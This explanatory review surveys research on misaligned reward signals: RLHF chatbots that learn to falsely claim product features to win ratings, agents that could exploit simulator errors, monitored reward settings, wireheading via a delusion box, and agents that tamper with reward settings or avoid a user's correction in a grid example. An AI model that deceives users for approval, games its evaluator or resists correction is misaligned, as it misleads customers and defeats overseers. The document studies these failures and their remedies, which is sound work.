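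The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each case, the customer has a requirement and three options to choose from. The chatbot has a list of eight features for each option, some of which may be unspecified, and the customer can't see the list. The customer's true utility is 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest 8K set costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

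A 70-billion-parameter model played the customer, simulated the consequences and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. It made the comparisons either straight after the conversations (*immediate feedback*) or after the simulated customer had learned some of the consequences, such as whether the chosen television had 8K resolution (*partial hindsight*). The researchers trained chatbots with two standard methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the chatbot directly to the recorded comparisons, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a reward model and then has the chatbot generate new answers to maximize that model's score.

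The table shows the shopping results for the smaller of the two chatbots, which had 7 billion parameters. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Method | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings were almost perfect, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. The gap between rating and utility was wider with PPO. Goodhart's law would predict this if PPO optimizes the surrogate harder, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while lowering true utility, and hindsight improved utility.

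In one conversation, a customer needed an 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it had 8K, although the chatbot's information didn't specify that set's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set, the cheapest one known to be suitable.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how common such claims were in chatbots from the same experiments. When the information about the cheapest item didn't mention the feature the customer wanted, the rate at which one chatbot claimed that the item had it rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the item lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also questioned the model directly about the products, and concluded that RLHF had weakened the link between the facts and the model's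 claims more than it had confused the model about the facts.

### The human study

The researchers then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios. For each scenario, 10 people used the version trained on immediate feedback and 10 used the version trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

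| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better chatbot. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility, but ratings of the other chatbot did.

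The study supports the diagnosis more strongly than the general use of the remedy. Participants were assigned a requirement and weren't spending their own money. The chatbot's replies were written in advance, and the outcome was a single fact about a product, which is much easier to simulate than the effects of medical or financial advice. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all 10 scenarios. But a simulator that agreed with people only 75% of the time would match all 10 about one time in 18. All the positive results for hindsight simulation described here come from the team that proposed it.

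### Can the chatbot exploit the simulator?

A simulator can also be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors matter less than they seem to because the chatbot can't influence them. Immediate feedback depends on the customer's beliefs, which the conversation shapes, while hindsight feedback depends on the simulator's predictions, and the designer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. The chatbot can still affect which television the customer buys, but making the customer more optimistic about it doesn't improve how it performs in the simulation.

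For example, suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to a customer, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If a television has a 20% chance of being suitable, buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average.

| Who predicts the outcome | Predicted chance that it is suitable | Reward if the customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, after an honest description | 20% | −0.6 |
| Customer, after a false claim | 90% | +0.8 |
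| Simulator that is somewhat too optimistic | 40% | −0.2 |
| Simulator that is far too optimistic | 60% | +0.2 |

Under immediate feedback, the false claim raises the reward from −0.6 to 0.8. The somewhat optimistic simulator gives −0.2 whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot gets a higher reward if the customer buys nothing. Buying nothing is the right decision, even though the simulator's estimate is twice the true chance.

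The far too optimistic simulator's output also doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, but it rewards a bad purchase. This gives the chatbot a reason to get the customer to buy the television, and a false claim is still an effective way to do that. Separating prediction from evaluation removes the incentive to manipulate the prediction, but leaves an incentive to find products that the simulator overrates. A chatbot that can choose among many products is more likely to find one. The same problem arises when searching through many actions for the highest value on a surrogate index.

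Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. The method therefore tolerates some inaccuracy in the simulator. The test doesn't show what would happen if the simulator consistently overrated certain products and the chatbot had enough time to discover them.

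The separation was also incomplete in the experiments, because the evaluator saw both the conversation and the simulated outcome. A charming or misleading chatbot could still have influenced the comparison. A stricter version would compute the reward from the simulated outcome alone, but it would miss anything that matters about the conversation itself, such as rudeness.

Partial hindsight can also leave out the information that would expose bad advice. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although it had information that a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 machine, which met the requirement, and nothing in the simulated outcome revealed the cheaper one. Showing the evaluator every option's features, which the researchers call *oracle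 hindsight*, would have exposed the omission. That is easy in this set-up because the designer knows all the options, but real advice can omit options the designer doesn't know about.

Late outcomes require a long simulation. If the simulation stops after N steps, the paper bounds the resulting error in the difference between two returns by

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

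With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 simulated steps, the bound is about 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 60, so simulating 50 steps guarantees almost nothing. The bound covers only what happens after the simulation stops. It excludes mistakes within the simulation, which probably grow as it runs further ahead.

More training may also make a model more sensitive to what its evaluator rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained one version of a model to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty, and another to believe the reverse. This difference in beliefs had little effect on how often the model broke a promise or falsified a log early in reinforcement learning, but a much larger effect later. The experiment didn't involve simulated outcomes, but a model that adapts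 to its grader in this way might also adapt to a simulator's regular mistakes.

As with a surrogate index, the designer can check the simulator against a random sample of real outcomes. For their own problem, Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining many evaluations that need few resources and use partial information with a smaller number that need more resources and use everything that happened. For the CUDA agent, that could mean inspecting the computer itself after some runs instead of reading the log.

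## Can an agent learn to pursue outcomes whose reward it never sees?

Inspecting the computer after every run would be expensive, so someone has to decide which runs to inspect. In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent decides. At each step it chooses an action and whether to pay a fixed *query cost*, c, to see the reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a simple version of the problem, in which the agent can query only the reward for its current action and sees the answer at once.

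Rewards count towards the return whether or not the agent looks at them. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define the return as

$$\text{Return} = \sum_{t} \left(r_t - c\, i_t\right)$$

where $i_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't. They give the example of a medical trial with two cheap treatments, in which doctors charge £5,000 per patient to evaluate whether a treatment worked. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. The next patient's health matters as much as anyone's, but it may no longer be worth £5,000 to find out how that patient did.

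### When to stop looking

If the agent faces the same set of options every time, as in a bandit problem, the best strategy is to query the reward for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so if querying wasn't worthwhile before, it isn't worthwhile now. A well-designed agent may therefore collect most of its reward without seeing it.

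The agent still loses more reward while learning than it would in an ordinary bandit. Theorists study both settings as cases of *partial monitoring*, a family of problems in which the agent's feedback may not reveal its reward. They sort these problems into four classes by how fast the worst-case regret must grow with the number of rounds, n.

| Class | Growth of regret | Size at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants | Example |
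|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One option is known to be best |
| Easy | √n | 1,000 | Ordinary bandit |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | Bandit with a query cost |
| Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 | Bandit whose rewards never appear |

A query cost makes the problem hard because finding the better arm can use up all the reward the agent would gain from it. Suppose that two arms differ by 0.01 in average reward and the agent plays a million rounds. Telling the arms apart takes roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses an average of only 0.01 each time it observes the worse arm, so it loses at most 100 over the whole comparison. With a query cost of 1, the agent loses 10,000 on queries, the same amount it would lose by playing the worse arm in every round.

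To decide when to stop querying, the agent has to consider several queries together, because one more result rarely changes which arm looks best. If it values each query separately, it will stop too early. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which arm looks best. The agent queries only if the total cost of those queries is low enough compared with the loss it expects from committing to the arm that currently looks best. In their simulations this rule was never quite the best, but it was more robust than the alternatives to changes in the query cost.

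When actions lead to new states, the agent also has to decide which rewards are worth querying. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning the reward for that position couldn't change any decision. Schulze and Evans compare two corridors. In one, the only choice comes at the far end, and the agent should query only there. In the other, the choice comes at the start, and the agent should query all along both branches, because every reward on a branch affects whether it is worth taking.

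### Why ordinary exploration methods don't look

Standard algorithms explore by trying actions that might turn out to be good. This doesn't work for queries, which let the agent see an action's reward, because taking an action with a query always yields c less than taking the same action without one. An optimistic algorithm such as UCB acts as if its highest plausible estimates were correct, and Thompson sampling acts as if a randomly drawn estimate were correct. Querying has no benefit if the rewards are already known, so neither algorithm has a reason to do it. A TD learner assigns a lower value to each action with a query than to the same action without one, so it learns to avoid queries.

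Schulze and Evans instead used a tree search, which simulates possible futures, including the rewards the agent might see if it queried them. Their first version queried far too little because, after a simulated query, the simulation continued with actions that ignored the answer. Even if one arm had given a reward ten times out of ten, the simulated agent was just as likely to pick the other, so the information appeared worthless. The improved version lets the simulated agent learn from simulated rewards. It came close to the best possible performance on small problems and beat simpler methods on larger ones, but Schulze and Evans also found obstacles to scaling it up.

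### A monitor that can hide the reward

In active reinforcement learning, paying always reveals the reward. In practice, the evaluator may be away, or the agent may first have to switch on a sensor. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a more general model in 2024. The environment produces a reward $r^E$ at every step, and a separate process, the *monitor*, determines what the agent sees:

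$$\hat{r}^E = r^E \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{r}^E = \bot$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for a blank. The monitor has its own state, such as whether a sensor is on or how much battery it has left, and the agent's actions can change that state. It also produces its own reward, $r^M$, which is usually a cost for observing. The agent tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right]$$

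This sum includes the true environment reward even on steps where the agent does not see it. The formal results assume that the monitor never shows a false reward value.

*Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor. A small coin lies one step to the agent's left and a large coin several steps to its right. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can't discover this without pushing it.

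Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1, and the large coin is worth 1 and is five steps away. Pushing the button gives a reward of −0.2 and takes no time. Each episode ends when the agent takes a coin. With γ = 0.99, the large coin's discounted value at the start of the episode is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96.

| Behaviour | Total over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| Take the small coin every time, without looking | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
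| Push the button and take the large coin every time | 100 × (0.96 − 0.2) = 76 |
| Look at each coin once, then take the large coin without looking | (0.1 − 0.2) + (0.96 − 0.2) + 98 × 0.96 ≈ 95 |

An optimistic agent follows the first row. If it initially assumes both coins are worth 1, it heads for the nearer one. It then sees a blank, which gives it no reason to lower its estimate, so it makes the same choice in every later episode.

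An agent that records blanks as zero estimates that taking the large coin unobserved is worth nothing, so it can end up in the second row, like the plant-watering robot that kept requesting monitoring. Discarding the steps with blanks doesn't solve the problem either. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried this, the robot learned to request monitoring whenever it watered a plant, because it could learn the value of watering only from steps where it saw the reward.

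The robot did better when it learned to predict the missing rewards. But if an agent also uses these predictions to decide where to explore, bad predictions can keep it from collecting the data that would correct them.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling avoid this circle by separating exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, including the monitor's states and actions. At step t, it finds the combination it has tried least often, N times, and computes

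$$\beta = \frac{\log t}{N}$$

If β is above a fixed threshold, the agent goes to that combination and tries it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the agent must have tried every combination at least 10 times by step 10,000, but only 14 by step 1,000,000. The share of time it spends exploring therefore shrinks towards zero.

The agent learns a separate value function for reaching each combination, using an artificial reward of 1 for arriving, which no monitor can hide. In the coin example, the agent will eventually push the button and visit both coins, even if it estimates that doing so isn't worthwhile. The researchers prove that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy if the agent can get from any combination to any other and every environment reward is visible under some conditions.

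The experiments compared the method with five others on small grid worlds and a simulated river crossing. Each task had a version with fully visible rewards and five versions with different monitors. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, without a penalty. With the other four, the agent had to ask for the reward, push a button, find whichever expert was available or complete a sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs of each version, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every task and monitor. Optimism worked as well as any method could when all rewards were visible and nothing happened by chance, but hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random was enough to make it settle on poor policies.

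These scores come from separate tests in which the agent used what it had learned without exploring. During training, it kept exploring and looking at rewards after it had found the best policy. The experiments therefore show that the method learns what to do, but not that it keeps the penalty for looking low. The method also tries every combination, including ones that could never matter, and stores a value function for each, which would be impractical in a large environment.

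### Assuming the worst about rewards that never appear

The convergence proof doesn't apply if even one environment reward is never visible. The agent can't learn to seek or avoid an action if nothing it does will reveal the action's reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* therefore uses a weaker goal, *minimax-optimality*. It considers every version of the task that would look the same to the agent. These versions differ only in the rewards that never appear. In the worst version, $M_\downarrow$, all of those rewards take the lowest possible value. A minimax-optimal policy is one that is best in that version:

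$$\pi_\downarrow \in \arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}$$

The true hidden rewards can't be lower than the assumed ones, so the policy's real return is at least as high as its worst-case value. But the agent gives up any gain it can't verify. In the paper's illustration, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. It will go up for the gold even if the chest is on the left.

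That loss can be large. In the paper's experiments, the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10. Suppose the designer has good reason to be 95% sure that the chest is on the left. Going left is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, more than four times as much as the gold. The minimax rule does not use such information. A donor in Alice's position who followed it would keep her money, because she could never rule out that her gift did no good. The rule also becomes more cautious the lower the designer sets the minimum possible reward.

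Assuming the worst from the beginning would also stop the agent from investigating rewards that it could see with some effort. The paper's algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for looking. In those episodes, the agent earns an artificial reward for trying actions whose real reward it has never seen but might still be able to see. After n failed attempts, the highest chance of seeing the reward that the algorithm still considers plausible is

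$$p_{\max} = 1 - e^{-b/n}$$

where b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, this is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest. In the remaining episodes, it treats every reward it has never seen as the worst possible. The number of looking episodes grows only logarithmically, so they take up a shrinking share of training.

The researchers prove the first upper bound on the number of steps in which an algorithm of this kind acts noticeably worse than a minimax-optimal policy. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor reveals some reward only one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as high as it would be if the reward always appeared. They also show that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ. Bandit problems in which outcomes go missing at random behave similarly.

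In one test, a grid contained the gold, the chest, the snake and several cells with a hidden reward of −10. A button switched on monitoring, which subtracted 0.2 from the reward at each step. The algorithm learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the chest, even when monitoring revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 method kept visiting the hidden cells because its initial estimates of their rewards were random and it received no data that would correct them.

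This test favours pessimism because the hidden cells actually had the worst possible reward. The researchers note that the 2024 method would eventually avoid such cells if it started with pessimistic guesses. A broader comparison on 48 tasks from the 2024 paper is more persuasive. The new algorithm did better on 43 and about the same on 5, although the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

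### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

A person who has learned to water plants in the living room can water the ones in the bedroom without supervision. The algorithms above can't generalize this way because they treat every state as unrelated to the others. Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave their plant-watering robot a neural network that predicts rewards from what the robot sees around it. The room was a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants in random positions, which allows more than 10¹⁸ states, too many to visit one by one.

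In the first test of this idea, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. By the formal definition, no algorithm can solve this task, because the robot cannot distinguish this world from one in which the plants on the right need no water. But the robot watered the plants on both sides and earned about as much reward on the right as on the left. The network in effect generalized as if plants that look alike have similar needs, which was correct, though nothing the robot observed on the right could have confirmed it.

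The researchers then added four cacti to the unmonitored side and deducted a point whenever the robot watered one. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often. It had never seen a reward indicating that some plants shouldn't be watered when they look dry.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The researchers repeatedly drew N of these models and improved the robot's policy according to the average of the k models that rated it worst. Suppose that N is 10 and k is 5, and that for an unfamiliar plant, seven models predict +1 for watering and three predict −1. The average of all ten predictions is 0.4, which would favour watering, but the robot is trained on the five lowest, which average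 −0.2.

The researchers tested the cautious robot in a garden where the monitored side had ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored side also had types that the robot had never seen. Without caution, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4 times per episode on average, about as often as ordinary plants, though the result varied widely between runs. The robot received each plant type as a three-digit code, and this type's code was the exact opposite of the cactus code. The researchers suggest that the network therefore treated it as a "super-plant". With the five-of-ten rule, the robot watered this type 80% less and ordinary plants on the same side 17% more.

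The experiment measured how often the robot watered the unfamiliar plants, but not whether they needed water. If they did, a cautious robot would have let them dry out. Like the minimax rule, this approach protects the agent from unseen losses but can make it miss unseen gains. It is less extreme than minimax, though, because the agent still acts on an unseen reward when all its models agree.

### Two worlds that look the same

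Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot could generalize from some visible rewards, but Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) begins with a problem in which the agent has no evidence to learn from. There are two actions, A and B, and two possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After action A | Good state, reward 1 | Bad state, reward 0 |
| After action B | Bad state, reward 0 | Good state, reward 1 |

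The agent begins in a neutral state with a reward of ½. It knows the reward of each state but doesn't know which world it is in. It observes the same thing at every step, whatever it does, so it can't learn from experience which action is better. It can choose again at every step, so no mistake is permanent.

If the two worlds are equally likely, every policy earns ½ per step on average. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn 1 on every step after the first. With discounting, the difference is

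$$\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99, the informed agent's return is 99.5 and the uninformed agent's is 50, so the regret is 49.5. The regret stays at ½ per step however long the uninformed agent tries to learn. Assuming the worst doesn't help, because either action could be the one that earns 0.

One apparent way to avoid the problem is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed. The agent could always calculate this number, and the replacement would not change any policy's average return. In Kosoy's example, the expected reward is ½ at every step under every policy, so after the replacement the agent gets the best achievable return, 50, and its regret is zero.

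But replacing the rewards with expected rewards doesn't make the agent any better at reaching the good state. It only lowers the standard the agent is compared with. Regret normally compares the agent with one that knows the true world. After the replacement, the comparison agent knows what it will observe, but its reward is still calculated as if nobody knew which state was good. Using expected rewards is harmless for choosing actions, since the ranking of policies stays the same, but it is misleading as a test of whether the agent can learn, because regret no longer includes the loss from not knowing the reward.

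### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy's solution is to restrict which rewards a designer may use. She proposes defining states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* specifies, for every course of action the agent might take from now on, how likely each sequence of observations would be. If two states give the same probabilities for every course of action, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The good and bad states in the example differ only in their labels in the model, so they become one state and the problem can't arise.

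An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be *continuous*, so that observations in the very distant future can change the reward only slightly. It must also be *affine*, which means that a state that behaves like a coin flip between two others gets the average of their rewards. The agent could never tell such a state from a real coin flip, so any other reward would depend on something unobservable.

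Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions are exactly the rewards that an experiment can estimate. For every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and a rule for scoring what the agent observes during it, such that the average score equals the reward of the world's state when the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, together with a scoring rule whose scores stay within fixed limits, defines an instrumental reward function.

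The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average even though a single result may be far off. Suppose the reward is the share of children in a region who are free of malaria, and the true share is 80%. An agent could test one child chosen at random and record 1 if the child has no malaria and 0 otherwise. The average over many such tests would approach 0.8, even though each test gives only 0 or 1.

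An agent can learn to produce an outcome even if checking the outcome destroys it. Kosoy imagines Clippy, a hypothetical agent that values paperclips, with a closed box of scrap metal. Levers on the outside control machinery that can bend the metal into paperclips. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin whatever is there. It can practise with the levers and occasionally open the shutter to check the results. Once it has learned to make paperclips, it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to preserve them, so nearly all of its reward comes from paperclips it never sees.

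The reward can also be hidden when everything else is visible. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see what every ball is made of, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. It could learn this by weighing a few balls, and then sort the rest by sight.

Kosoy's regret bound applies to situations like this one, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know how the world works. It says that there are policies whose average regret per step approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1, which gives the agent a longer future in which to use what it learns. Apart from a constant, the regret is at most

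$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

With the constant set to 1, this is about 0.19 at γ = 0.999 and 0.024 at γ = 0.999999. In the example with two indistinguishable worlds, the average regret approaches ½ instead. The constant is larger when the experiment takes longer, the possible reward functions are more complex, or an unlucky state can set the agent back further.

Discounting by γ gives the agent a horizon of roughly n = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound is about n^(−1/3) per step, or n^(2/3) in total. This is the rate for bandits with a query cost, which Kosoy describes as a special case of her setting. In both cases, looking takes time or money that the agent could otherwise use to earn reward.

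The policy behind the bound draws a hypothesis at random, according to how likely each seems, and acts as if it were true for a random length of time. It then runs the experiment, updates its beliefs and draws again. Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it is Thompson sampling, which would never choose to give up reward for information, so the policy runs the experiment on a schedule. The 2024 exploration method and the looking episodes of the model-based algorithm also make the agent observe rewards when its value estimates give it no reason to.

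The bound is a mathematical result that Kosoy did not test empirically. The designer must specify the experiment and the scoring rule in advance, so the agent learns how to achieve the goal but not what the goal should be. Kosoy also warns that a second term, which the bound omits because it eventually becomes negligible, could be large in realistic problems with huge numbers of states. The bound also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it doesn't cover actions that would destroy the agent.

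## Should reward depend on the world or on what the agent perceives?

The monitors described above sometimes hide a reward but never show a false one. An agent that can change what its own sensors report could produce false readings, so it matters what its reward depends on. An *observation-based reward* depends on what the agent or its sensors perceive, while a *state-based reward* depends on how the world is, whether or not anyone perceives it.

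A designer could reward a cleaning robot either when its camera shows a clean floor or when the floor is actually clean. The two rewards agree as long as the camera works and points at the floor. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, it collects the observation-based reward but not the state-based one.

One argument for state-based reward is that people who build agents care about how those agents change their environment, and any reward signal the agent processes is only a proxy for those changes (de Blanc, 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*). The proxy may be easier for an agent to change than the environment. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate their own brains' pleasure centres kept doing so and neglected to eat. Researchers call the equivalent behaviour in machines *wireheading*.

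### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a thought experiment. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the outside world and a program d to the box. The world sends back an observation o, but the agent sees

$$o' = d(o)$$

At first, d leaves the observations unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that displays anything, including the maximum reward of 1.

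Suppose honest work yields 0.6 per step, and the box displays 1.0 while the agent produces nothing.

| Option | What the agent produces | Observation-based reward | State-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delusion box | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two rewards rank the options in opposite order. The agent that prefers the box isn't making a mistake and may know exactly what the box does, so more experience won't change its preference.

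The agent doesn't even have to be sure that the box exists. If the probability is p, trying to use the box is worth at least p. Ring and Orseau compare this with a generous estimate of honest work, which assumes that it would earn a perfect 1 if there were no box. The agent will switch to the box at the latest when

$$p > 0.6\,p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-0.6} \approx 0.71$$

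If honest work yielded 0.6 in either case, the agent would switch at 60%. An agent with the state-based reward would not switch at any probability.

Removing the reward channel doesn't solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is to reach a certain sequence of observations, and one whose goal is to predict its observations correctly. The first can program the box to show that sequence, and the second can program it to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But few designers want an agent whose only goal is to learn.

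An agent with a delusion box might still cause harm. In a second version of the thought experiment, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Under certain simplifying conditions, a reward-maximizing agent then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because once it has set its displayed reward to 1, it only has to avoid losing it. These arguments concern idealized agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau don't offer all of them as rigorous proofs. The box also resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like, although Nozick was asking what is good for a person.

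### Valuing histories and models

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that an agent built to maximize its expected rewards will often work against the people who built it. One alternative is an *observation-utility maximizer*. It has a utility function U, which gives a score to each possible history h of its observations and actions, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score:

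$$\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

Dewey's main proposal goes further by using *value learners*, agents that start out unsure of the right utility function and learn it from whatever the designer has specified as evidence.

A reward maximizer can gain by changing how its evaluator assigns future rewards, for instance by threatening the evaluator or rewriting the program that computes the reward. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer has no such reason to change its utility function, because it judges every possible future by the function it has now. If a cleaning robot's current function values clean floors, it gives a low score to a future in which it has reprogrammed itself to value dirt.

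U still depends on what the sensors report, so if it simply counts images of clean floors, the robot gains by covering its lens. Since the history includes the robot's actions, U could be defined to exclude any image that follows the act of covering the lens. But then the designer has to think of every such trick in advance.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a more general remedy, based on how people evaluate things they can't see. Hibbard can't see his dogs as he writes, but his mental model of the house makes him confident that they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. He has a reason to avoid delusions, because they would prevent him from knowing how the dogs are. A film on television doesn't mislead him, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his model of the real world.

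An agent of this kind first uses its history to infer a model of the environment. It then computes utility from the states z that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(h, z)$$

In the delusion box example, the agent's history shows that it switched the box on and did no work. The agent infers that it produced nothing and assigns that history a utility of 0, even though the display reads 1.0. The display can affect the agent's utility only as evidence about the world, and the agent gives that evidence no weight because the box is on.

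Hibbard proves in a small example that an agent would refuse the box. The world contains three on-off variables that follow a repeating pattern, except for a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also use the box to set its own observations to anything it likes. As long as it watches the two real variables, it can work out the third exactly. If it overwrote its observations, it would miss the slips, and after 100 steps its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time. The agent therefore earns more by leaving its observations unaltered.

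That reason disappears in a fully predictable world, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world. The box then neither helps nor harms the agent. The method also requires the designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy", one of Hibbard's examples, works only if the agent can later find John Smith and his health in the model. If it finds no match, the agent fails or keeps looking.

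### Rocks, diamonds and reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse such designs by drawing arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

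The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the world:

$$\text{action} \to \text{world} \to \text{observation} \to \text{reward}$$

There are two other paths to a higher reward, and using either of them is *reward tampering*:

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{sensors} \to \text{observation} \to \text{reward}$$

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first of these with a simulated grid, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. The program computes the reward as

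$$R = \theta_D \times \text{diamonds in goal} + \theta_R \times \text{rocks in goal}$$

The correct settings are θ_D = 1 and θ_R = −1, but the program starts with settings that reward rocks instead of diamonds. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles let the agent flip each setting between −1 and 1 itself.

An agent that brings in only one diamond under the correct settings earns 1. If it changes both settings to 1 and brings in a diamond and a rock, it earns 2, although the designer would value that result at 1 − 1 = 0. An ordinary reward maximizer will therefore tamper with the settings and collect everything.

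One remedy, as in Dewey's design, is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function. Later settings then have no direct effect on how it scores a plan. But they still affect what the agent will do later, so an agent that accounts for this will protect its current settings. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

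Other designs make the agent pursue what the user intends instead of whatever the program currently says.

| Design | Which link it removes | What the agent does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximization | None | Changes both settings to 1, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, with later changes taken into account | From later settings to the score of a plan | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
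| Current reward function, with later changes ignored | Also from later settings to the actions it plans | Accepts the correction, collects diamonds |
| Intended reward function, learned from the user | From the user's data to the reward, except as evidence | Goes to the user to learn, then collects diamonds |
| The settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | From the agent's actions to the settings that count | Predicts the correction, collects diamonds |

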